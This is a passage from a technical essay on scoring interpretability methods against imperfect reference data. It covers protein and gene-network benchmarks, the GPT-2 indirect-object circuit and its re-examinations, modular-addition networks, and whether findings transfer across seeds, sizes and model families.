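Another way to avoid circularity is to collect predictions before the labels exist. The Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a recurring competition, does this for protein function. *LAFA* explains that entrants submit predictions, curators continue adding labels, and the organisers then score the predictions against the labels added since. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fourth round included 148 methods and a five-year wait. Rankings were stable over the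 years in the traditional categories, but less stable for proteins that already had some labels of the same kind before the deadline.

Few people developing interpretability methods can wait five years, but they can imitate the design by choosing features and training probes on an old release of a database, then testing them on labels added since. This prevents labels from leaking into the test through the probe. However, new labels still go to the proteins that biologists chose to study, and a protein without a new label may still have the function.

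### Gene networks and the choice of reference

Some references for gene regulation list where a regulator attaches to DNA, some list which genes change activity when biologists disable the regulator, and others collect links from published papers. A regulator can attach near a gene without affecting it, and disabling a regulator can affect some genes only indirectly, through other genes. A method can therefore do well against one reference and badly against another even if neither contains an error.

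McCalla, Fotuhi Siahpirani and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying strengths and weaknesses of methods for computational network inference*, tested eleven methods on seven single-cell datasets, using references from experiments that measured where regulators bind and experiments that disabled regulators. By overall scores, most methods recovered the recorded links only modestly well, and simple correlation matched or beat many specialised algorithms. McCalla and colleagues conclude that the field needs better references as well as better methods.

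Kendiukhov (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Instability Across Evaluation Protocol Axes in Gene Regulatory Network Benchmarking*, measured how much the details of a test affect rankings. Using existing results for six methods in human kidney, lung and immune tissue, he counted how often the better of two methods became the worse when one part of the test changed:

| What changed | Comparisons | Order reversed |
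|---|---|---|
| Which gene pairs the methods had to rank | 135 | 16.3% |
| Tissue | 135 | 19.3% |
| Reference network | 106 | 32.1% |
| How gene names were matched | 165 | 0% |

Random scores would reverse about half of the comparisons, so the rankings do contain information. But two papers that each use a different reference can easily end up with different winners. The ranking was also less stable across tissues when the test was restricted to the best-documented gene pairs. Changing the tissue reversed 4.4 per cent of comparisons when all pairs were included, but 31.1 per cent when pairs were limited to known regulators and known targets.

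The percentages are less certain than they look. Six methods form only 15 pairs, so every set of 135 comparisons uses each pair nine times, but the published margins of error treat the comparisons as independent. Some of the methods are random baselines, and their order relative to each other is meaningless. The figure for reference networks comes from immune tissue alone.

Kendiukhov also reports that changes in the share of true links among the candidates caused none of the reversals. This had to be true, because he defines the gap between two methods as that share multiplied by a remainder. The share is always positive, so only the remainder can change the gap's sign. Adjusting scores for the share of true links therefore can't make an unstable ranking stable.

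### Circuits found by hand

Interpretability researchers also use manually identified circuits as reference data. In 2023, Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, the automatic circuit-finding method, and tested whether it could rediscover several of these circuits. One is a circuit in GPT-2 small for comparing years. Given a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17__, the model assigns more probability to endings above 32. ACDC selected 68 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

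ACDC's match with the hand-found circuits is impressive, but those circuits, like a protein database, can be incomplete or wrong. They may omit backup heads, in which case a method that correctly finds one is marked wrong. They may also include a head whose role the investigators misjudged. People usually notice components with large effects first, so scoring against these circuits favours methods that do the same. The agreement is also partly circular, since ACDC automates the kind of patching experiment that people used to find the circuits. If patching gives misleading results for some component, ACDC may repeat the investigators' mistake.

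Converting a published circuit into an answer key also requires judgement. The description may list the circuit's attention heads and the main connections between groups of heads, but not which individual edges belong to it. Two people could therefore produce different keys from the same paper and then rank methods differently.

Scoring circuits by faithfulness doesn't require a known correct circuit, but in 2024 Miller and colleagues found that the scores are highly sensitive to apparently minor choices about how to ablate the rest of the network. These choices include whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and what to replace each activation with. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends on the ablation used to test it.

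The Eiffel Tower prompt can show why (the figures are again invented). Suppose a component outside the proposed circuit detects that the next word should be a city and makes all city names more likely. One researcher replaces its activation with the average over prompts about landmarks. This barely changes the component's effect, and the circuit gives "Paris" a probability of 0.78, close to the whole network's 0.80. Another researcher uses the average over ordinary web text, which removes the boost for city names, and the probability of "Paris" falls to 0.10.

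With the landmark average, the circuit only has to pick the right city, whereas with the web average it also has to establish that the answer is a city. An answer key based on the landmark average will omit the component that establishes this, and a method that uses the web average will score lower for including it. If both researchers had measured how strongly the circuit prefers "Paris" to "Rome", they could have got the same result, because the component raises both names equally. A published circuit is therefore usable as reference data only if it comes with its prompts, its measure of behaviour and its type of ablation.

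When a method finds an attention head that the reference circuit omits, anyone with the model's weights can ablate the head, both alone and together with suspected backup heads. This makes disputed heads much easier to investigate than disputed proteins. Researchers who need a more reliable reference can use InterpBench's constructed circuits, although these are less realistic.

### A procedure for scoring against imperfect references

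The following steps apply to databases and, with small changes, to published circuits.

1. Fix the versions before scoring anything. Record the database release, the model weights and the rules for matching names. For a circuit, publish the list of edges, the prompts and the ablation. Check which labels were already available when anyone trained the model or probe.

2. Keep "unlabelled" separate from "false". A simple scheme has categories for functions shown by direct experiment, functions inferred from similarity, proteins without a label, and proteins that someone tested without finding the function. *EC-Bench*, a benchmark for predicting enzyme functions, notes that a model's extra predictions might be corrections to the reference, and that only experiments can tell. The zinc feature's precision could then appear as a range, from 0.57 if all its unlabelled proteins are errors to 0.97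 if none are.

3. Use matched controls. Compare labelled proteins with unlabelled ones that biologists have studied about as much, and keep whole families of similar sequences out of the training data. In his study of single-cell models, Kendiukhov paired each gene that responded to an experiment with five that did not respond but had similar activity statistics. On these matched genes, attention scored only 0.609 and still added nothing to the simple statistics. For a circuit, the equivalent control is a random set of the same number of heads from the same layers.

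4. Verify a random sample of the method's findings, including some that agree with the reference. Suppose a laboratory tests 20 of the zinc feature's 60 labelled proteins and 20 of its 40 unlabelled ones, and finds that 19 and 12 of them bind zinc. This suggests 57 true cases among the labelled proteins and 24 among the unlabelled ones, for a precision of 0.81. The estimate matches the earlier one but doesn't assume that labels are missing at random. Its margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so small differences between methods need larger samples.

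5. Ask experts to review disagreements without telling them which method produced each one. They should be able to answer "method wrong", "reference wrong" or "undecided". Developers should submit a rival method's disagreements to the same review, because otherwise they will correct the reference only where it hurts their own method.

6. Score every method against at least two references that record different kinds of evidence, and report the results separately. Kendiukhov recommends also using at least two sets of candidate pairs and reporting how many rankings reverse. This is cheap, because researchers can rescore existing predictions without running the methods again.

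7. Publish the raw score next to the corrected one, with the assumed rates of false and missing labels. If a plausible change in those rates would put a different method first, the developers should report the comparison as undecided.

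## How results accumulate on one system

Researchers have studied two systems often enough to show whether results on the same system build on one another. One is GPT-2 small on a task where it completes a sentence with the correct person's name. The other is a family of tiny networks trained on modular addition, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock.

### The indirect-object circuit

The GPT-2 task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". A person could solve it by listing the names so far, crossing out any that appears twice, and saying the one left. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that do something similar.

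They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component passes directly to another and leaves its other connections alone. The replacement values came from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that they carried no right answer. The search produced a circuit of 26 heads:

| Heads | Number | Role in the example |
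|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads | 9 | Detect at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and record where |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject, here John) | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
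| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over the copying if someone ablates the name movers |

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". It averaged 3.56 for the whole model, and the circuit alone reproduced 87 per cent of it. They also tested the prediction that, if the model works by detecting repeated names, a second mention of Mary should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model scored "John" higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John.

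Wang and colleagues also published the problems their own checks exposed, which gave later researchers a list of things to explain. When they ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. A smaller circuit without the negative and backup heads came closer to the whole model's logit difference than the full circuit did. They also compared the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. The results were similar when the heads were chosen at random, but a deliberate search found choices for which the results differed by 3.09, almost the whole original effect. Evidently the model has other ways of doing the task that the circuit omits.

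### The heads that lower the right answer

Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads hedge the model's predictions, so that it is less confident when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10, on ordinary web text. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components predict "love" again, and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. In an IOI sentence, the head suppresses "Mary" in the same way when the name movers copy it, even though "Mary" is the correct answer.

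To measure how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. This preserved 76.9 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions. They can't say exactly when the head acts or how strongly, but they replaced a guess based on one artificial task with an account of what the head usually does. The account fits the idea of hedging, since suppressing naive copies makes the model better calibrated.

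Copy suppression also explained part of the compensation that had surprised Wang and colleagues. Ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, because "Mary" is no longer a confident prediction. The two negative heads accounted for 39 per cent of the compensation, and the backup heads use a different mechanism.

### Compensation after ablation

Wang and colleagues had asked whether such compensation, now known as self-repair, occurs outside their special case. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in several model families on ordinary text. Rushing and Nanda compared a head's direct contribution to the correct word's score with how much that score fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head contributes 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3.

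Self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Some of it involves no other head. Before producing scores, a transformer divides its activations by their overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Suppose the right word's score is 15 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 14.5, but if the activations also shrink and normalisation scales everything up by 2 per cent, the final score is 14.79, a drop of 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation may cause 30 per cent of self-repair, and doubted that any single mechanism explains the rest.

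Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute this. They think the supposed repair is a fixed relationship that is there before anyone ablates anything. Instead of removing a component's signal altogether, they varied its strength λ, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. A later component's contribution E then roughly followed a straight line:

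E(λ) = o + γλ

Here o is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ is the strength of the coupling. If o is 1 and γ is −1, the two parts cancel in a normal run, so the component contributes nothing. When the signal disappears, it contributes 1. Someone who tested only those two conditions would conclude that a backup had switched on.

Ahmad and colleagues developed this account on true-or-false questions in four larger language models, where 68 of 81 components fitted it. They then used the IOI circuit as an outside check. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven opposed the signal. This is a serious correction to the original description of backup heads, but three exceptions in ten are a lot for an account meant to explain self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues also attribute at most 4.5 per cent of the effect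 to normalisation, but their task and interventions differed from Rushing and Nanda's, so finding out whether the two estimates conflict would require running both measurements on the same heads and prompts.

### A misleading direction in layer 8

The circuit also helped researchers find a fault in *distributed alignment search*. A head or MLP block usually carries several kinds of information, so researchers often patch only one direction within its activations. Distributed alignment search finds such a direction by training it to change the model's answer in the desired way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the search can succeed with a direction the model doesn't normally use.

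Their smallest example is a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as

0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

Only the third hidden value carries the input to the output. The first has no effect on the output, and the second could have an effect but is 0 for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patched direction therefore seems to be where the network stores its input, although the patch didn't change h₃.

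Makelov and colleagues searched GPT-2 small for the signal that carries the position of the repeated name, first or second, to the name movers. According to Wang and colleagues, S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 send this signal, and the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues still found a convincing direction in that MLP block, as well as one in the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal should be. In the results below, a patch scores 100 per cent if it removed the model's average preference for the right name, and more if it reversed that preference.

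| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| The direction found in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP test removes | 127.5% |

The single direction in the MLP block had a far larger effect than the whole block, and most of that effect depended on a part of it that can't affect the output by itself. Makelov and colleagues therefore called it an illusion. The residual-stream direction passed the same test. This supports the original account of the position signal and makes it more precise.

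Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, rejected the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They pointed out that h₃ in the small network also fails the test. If one removes the part of the h₃ direction that can't affect the output, the patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8. They also noted that the MLP direction changed the model's actual choice in just 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would count as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had defended the logit difference as the better measure, because several components often share a task and one alone may be too weak to change the answer.

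Wu and colleagues are right that the decomposition test isn't enough to identify an illusion. But it would be wrong to list the MLP block as the source of the position signal, since patching the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer. Makelov and colleagues could recognise the problem because earlier work had mapped the components around that block. On an unfamiliar task, they might have mistaken the 46.7 per cent effect for a discovery.

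### Tests with sparse autoencoders

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used the circuit to test sparse autoencoders in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They used what was already known about the task to label each sentence with the right name, the repeated name and the order of the names, and computed a dictionary of directions for these properties. They then tested whether an autoencoder trained without labels could describe and edit the same activations as well as this dictionary could.

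The autoencoders found interpretable features but controlled the model less well than the labelled directions did. When the activations contained two relevant properties, an autoencoder tended to learn only the stronger one, even if it was only slightly stronger. Autoencoders also often split a yes-or-no property into many features that were hard to interpret. The comparison favours properties that people thought to label, but the editing test partly avoids this because it doesn't require anyone to interpret the features.

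Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of all 12 attention layers and found features with a causal role in the IOI circuit. The features confirmed parts of the earlier account and added detail about what the heads pass on. They also inspected the main features of all 144 heads and estimated that at least 90 per cent of the heads have several unrelated roles. "Name mover" is therefore best read as describing what a head does in IOI sentences. The copy suppression head in layer 10 looks like an exception, because copy suppression accounts for most of what it does on ordinary text.

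### Re-examinations in 2026

Most of this work concerned a single trained network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five replicas that Stanford trained from different seeds. In each replica, exactly one pair of heads was enough to score above 0.9 on the paper's measure. In OpenAI's model, no pair scored above 0.466, and the smallest sufficient set had three heads. These results don't contradict the original count of 26 heads, because the smallest set that passes a test can leave out heads that normally take part. But they suggest that the model the field usually studies is unusual. Five replicas are a small sample, and they were also trained on different text from OpenAI's model, so the seed may not be the cause.

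*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) finds more agreement between models by looking at directions instead of heads. In six models, from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-3.1, intervening on a limited set of directions reversed the answer. Removing the smallest such set at the second mention of the repeated name left GPT-2 small unable to tell the two names apart. The other five models could still do so fairly well, and a second intervention at the end of the sentence was needed to stop them. So the broad strategy seems to transfer better than the list of heads or the place where the model depends on them most.

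Other researchers have studied the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, which the original paper hardly examined. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model is right 79.7 per cent of the time, compared with 91.6 per cent in Wu and colleagues' work and 99.3 per cent in Wang and colleagues'. Much of the gap probably comes from scoring, though the prompts also differ. Wang and colleagues checked only whether "Mary" scored higher than "John", and a model can pass that test while predicting "the". *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) starts from the published groups of heads and looks for additions that make the circuit match the model's mistakes as well as its successes. Measuring faithfulness by average logit difference can't show whether the mistakes match, because a circuit can have the same average as the model while failing on different sentences.

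The circuit is now so well known that it has also become less useful as a test, because an AI agent that "discovers" it may only be repeating it from its training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main groups of heads and gives the numbers of some heads, though it credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley. Testing agents on the Stanford replicas is an easy remedy, because the memorized head numbers should mostly be wrong there.

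### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around to zero at a fixed number, much as clock hours start over after twelve. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. They concluded that the model places numbers around circles and adds their angles.

The method is easier to follow with 12 numbers. Each step is then 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 at 150. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0, −1) for 9 and (−0.87, 0.5) for 5. It combines them with two identities from school trigonometry:

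cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2, and 9 + 5 is 2 on a clock face. To choose an answer, the network scores each candidate by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, and the neighbouring candidates, 1 and 3, each get 0.87.

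This margin is small, so the network uses several circles with different step sizes. On a circle with steps of 150 degrees, the right answer, 2, again scores 1, but its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the right answer, 0 for its neighbours and at most 1 for any other candidate.

### Rival accounts of the small networks

Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks and found that some used another method, which they named the pizza. They called the trigonometric method the clock. As *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) restates the difference, the clock has to multiply parts of the two stored points, while the pizza adds the points. For 9 and 5, the midpoint of their points lies at 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, which also add up to 2, it lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. Both midpoints are therefore on the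 same line through the centre, and later layers can learn that this line means 2.

If θ is the angle of one step, the scores for a candidate c on one circle are

clock: cos θ(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos θ(a + b − c)

The two methods choose the same answer, but the pizza method's top score depends on how far apart the inputs are. For 9 + 5 the score is 0.5, and for 1 + 1 it is 1. Researchers can therefore tell the methods apart by their scores instead of guessing from the weights. Zhong and colleagues showed that the same task and nearly the same architecture can produce a different mechanism. They found the pizza method mostly in networks whose attention they had fixed to be uniform, so they did not show that Nanda and colleagues had misread their own network.

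Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda (2023) extended the trigonometric account to other operations, such as combining two successive shuffles of a few cards into one. In their account, the network stores each shuffle as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with every possible answer. Modular addition is a simple case in which the matrices are rotations. Networks trained from different seeds appeared to use the same general method, but with different sets of matrices.

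Dashiell Stander and colleagues studied networks that combine two shuffles of five or six cards, and reached a different conclusion. In their networks, neurons sorted the shuffles into groups, such as the 24 of the 120 five-card shuffles that move card 1 to position 3. Card 1's final position depends only on where the first shuffle puts it and where the second shuffle moves the card in that position. They argued that Chughtai and colleagues had described a different algorithm for the same problem.

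In 2024 Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both explanations had missed, and combined parts of the two. They tested their own explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. For 45 per cent of the networks they trained on five cards, the proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation, which is strong evidence that both were incomplete. However, their own explanation also fell short of the 95 per cent guarantee for more than half of the networks.

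*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) tries to reconcile the clock and the pizza. It compares both to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from several remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 14, for example, only 8 leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. The networks do this only approximately. In a network that adds modulo 59, a neuron that takes 15 turns around the circle responds similarly to numbers 4 apart, because 4 × 15 is 60, one more than 59. Several groups of such neurons together identify the answer.

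That network is a pizza model that Zhong and colleagues had released, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether someone else's training run happened to produce a pizza. The paper still acknowledges lower-level differences between the two kinds of network. Its reconciliation is useful as a general description of the strategy, but anyone predicting the effect of an intervention still has to know whether a network multiplies the stored points or adds them.

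### How much the shared subject helped

Sharing models and tasks helped disagreements surface. Wu and colleagues could answer the claim of an illusion on the same model and task, and Stander and colleagues could compare their explanation with an earlier one of the same operation. But sharing a task often didn't settle the dispute. Most researchers on modular addition trained their own networks, sometimes with different architectures, so two accounts that seemed to conflict could each be right about a different network. Released weights and large sets of retrained networks did more to settle such disputes.

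The IOI researchers reused the model, the head names and the logit difference, but changed the prompts more freely. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* uses 12 of its own. New prompts can reveal that a result is fragile, but they also make it harder to tell why two measurements differ.

The papers' authors also overlapped. Of the five IOI follow-ups from 2023 and 2024 described above, Nanda co-wrote all but the reply by Wu and colleagues, and Arthur Conmy, one of the original authors, co-wrote two. These researchers' familiarity with one another's work may have sped up progress more than the shared network did. The strongest objections to the prevailing account came from outside this group, from Wu and colleagues and later from Ahmad and colleagues.

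Methods and general phenomena carried over to other tasks and models better than the circuit did. Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in factual recall, and Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in other model families. But when Wang and colleagues looked briefly at GPT-2 medium, they found that some of the heads acting directly on the output didn't attend to the two names at all. The clock account, which came from small networks, also led to a finding in language models that few people would otherwise have known to look for. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent numbers partly on circles and add them in a similar way.

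### Sharing data and replications

The disputes above suggest that researchers should publish data along with a paper. Intervention results are a good place to start because they take little space. Measuring the effect of ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 10,000 prompts produces 1.44 million numbers, or about 6 megabytes. The heads' activations on the same prompts would take around 5 gigabytes at 15 tokens per prompt, but publishing them is less urgent because anyone with the weights and the prompts can regenerate them. Any file of ablation results should also specify the values that replaced the ablated activations.

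A catalogue of features or heads needs version numbers, because descriptions change. The entry for head 7 in layer 10 should record that Wang and colleagues named it a negative name mover in 2022, and that McDougall and colleagues attributed most of its effect to copy suppression in 2023. It should also identify the weights and prompts used to support each claim. Kissane and colleagues published their autoencoders with a page of examples for every feature, so a reader can check a feature's label against the text that activates the feature. When someone retrains an autoencoder, the new features should get new identifiers, even if some of them resemble old ones.

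Standard formats would prevent more mundane mistakes. Wang and colleagues write "10.7" for the head that McDougall and colleagues call "L10H7", and papers differ in which roles they give John and Mary. Software can easily convert head names, but it can't determine whether "accuracy" means that the correct name scored higher than the other name or that it was the most likely next word. A results file should therefore contain both names' scores and the most likely next word for every prompt, so that others can calculate either figure.

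Failed replications belong in the same record. Barez and colleagues describe growing demands for reproducible and falsifiable interpretability claims, and have released notebooks that reproduce key findings. A notebook that fails to reproduce a finding would be at least as informative, provided its author states whether the weights, the prompts or the intervention changed. Researchers should first rerun the original experiment exactly, then change one of these at a time.

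## How many systems to use, and when to replace one

To find out whether a result on GPT-2 small holds for other networks, researchers must repeat the work on networks that differ in known ways. If a new network does the task differently, the finding fails to transfer, but the method may still be working correctly. A good circuit-finding method should return different circuits for networks that contain different circuits.

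A finding can also transfer in some respects but not others. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five such respects: components in two networks may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at the same point in training, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights. Trott treats performing the same function as the minimum for calling two circuits the same.

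### What each comparison can show

| What changes | If the result recurs | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | It is not peculiar to the moment when training stopped | The network may have moved the job to other components |
| Random seed | The architecture, data and training method probably favour it | It depends on chance |
| Size | Work on a small network may apply to larger ones in its family | The larger network may use another solution, or the method may not cope with more components |
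| Training data | It does not depend on one collection of texts | The data or the seed may be responsible, and retraining on the old data with new seeds can tell which |
| Model family | A general claim about language models becomes more plausible | The cause is unclear, because families usually differ in architecture, data and tokenizer at once |

It makes sense to start with the smallest change. If a method fails on a new model family, a researcher who hasn't tried it on a new seed can't tell whether it would have failed there too.

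### Neurons and attention heads across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across Stanford's GPT-2 replicas, five small and five medium. For each neuron in one model, they compared its activity over 100 million tokens with that of neurons in the other four models of the same size, and found the most closely correlated neuron in each. They averaged the four correlations and subtracted a baseline calculated the same way after randomly mixing the other models' neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference exceeded 0.5.

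Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium model (1.3 per cent) passed. The share was the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 per cent in the small GPT-2. Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation, such as being active just after a comma. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the test finds only one-to-one matches, so it would miss a property that one network represents with a single neuron and another with ten. The low percentages are therefore a reason not to base a general claim on one neuron, but they don't show that the networks have little in common. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed five models through training and found that over 80 per cent of universal neurons were still universal at later checkpoints.

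Trott studied a simpler component, attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. In all of them, such heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their depth was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. The timing is also somewhat imprecise, because the early checkpoints are at 256, 512 and 1,000 steps, so heads that formed at 600 and 950 steps would seem to have formed at the same time. Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

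Even the details of developmental timing can vary between training runs. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of one small model and finds the same overall organisation in each, but one structure went through a stage in two of the runs that did not occur in the other two. Anyone who had studied only one run could have wrongly assumed that the structure always develops as it did in that run.

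### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Training a sparse autoencoder introduces randomness even when the network stays the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same data in the same order, and matched their features as closely as possible. Only 42 per cent of the features had a close counterpart. On Llama 3 8B, with autoencoders of 131,000 features, only 30 per cent did. When they trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35 per cent of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had convincing labels, so a feature that is easy to interpret may still be absent from the next run.

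Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of runs, while 10 per cent reappeared in no more than 5 per cent of runs. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the networks, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. The unstable features also mattered less to the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations. Removing them barely affected it, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

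Features can be unstable even when two runs have found the same thing. Suppose one autoencoder describes a plane with three directions 120 degrees apart, and another finds the same trio rotated by 60 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5. Both papers use a threshold of 0.7, so no features match even though both trios describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupied largely the same region of activation space. They reproduced the effect with artificial data, where autoencoders recovered ordinary features almost every time but recovered features squeezed into a plane only about a quarter of the time. This shows that squeezing features into a plane can make them unstable, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

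They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. Almost no features were stable, yet automatically written labels for them could still score well. Retraining the autoencoder with a few seeds is therefore a useful check on a labelled feature, and it takes little compute compared with retraining the network. But stability isn't worth maximising for its own sake. An older type of autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 per cent of the variance in the activations, against 89 per cent for the main type at similar sparsity.

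### Training time and model size

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training. Their four tasks included indirect object identification (IOI) and comparing years. Individual attention heads changed function during training. For example, one head in Pythia-160M began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, when other heads took over the copying.

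The strategy for IOI was more stable. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect passed through each of its main steps: detecting the repeated name, steering attention away from it and copying the other name. At every size from 160 million parameters up, the shares were generally above 50 per cent and changed little once the circuit had formed. Larger models used more components, and the types of component differed slightly between models. Pythia-160M's circuit, for example, had no duplicate-token heads.

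This is the best evidence that work on a small network can apply to a larger one, but it comes from a single model family and from easy tasks on which nearly all sizes ended up performing equally well. A larger network is unlikely to learn a new solution to a problem that a small one already solves.

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to use one model's circuits to predict another's. They scored each component of a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model by its importance to a task, and trained a matrix to convert these scores into scores for the components of a 3-billion-parameter model. On tasks not used to train the matrix, the predicted circuits' faithfulness averaged 0.44 across circuit sizes, compared with 0.38 for circuits found directly in the larger model by a gradient-based method and 0.25 for random conversion.

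The small model evidently supplied useful information, because scrambling its scores reduced the average to about 0.30. But the matrix had also learned from interventions on the larger model during the other tasks, which may explain why it beat the direct method. The results were weaker when the models differed more in size, and much weaker for Qwen 2.5.

### Different model families

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran the same procedure on three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE differs from the other two in sending each token through only some of its MLP blocks. Xu picked out heads by where they attend, ablated each group and compared the effect with that of random heads from the same layers. On IOI, accuracy changed by these numbers of percentage points:

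| Model | Previous-token heads ablated | Name movers ablated | S-inhibition heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −82 | +7 | −33 |
| OLMo 1B | +6 | −17 | −32 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | +26 | −18 | +1 |

A different group mattered most in each model. Across this task and three others, no two of the twelve task-model combinations had the same main cause at a similar strength. But each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may come from the random seed.

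The Pythia result seems to conflict with that of Tigges and colleagues, who found that name movers and copy suppression heads perform most of the final step in that family. Xu selected heads by attention pattern alone and measured accuracy, whereas Tigges and colleagues also required an effect on the answer and measured the gap between the two names' scores. The choice of measure matters, because ablating the S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy almost unchanged but cut that gap from 3.95 to 0.95. When Xu ablated Pythia's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, the model gave the wrong name the higher score, which fits the older account better. Someone should run both measurements on the same heads before concluding that the strategy differs between families.

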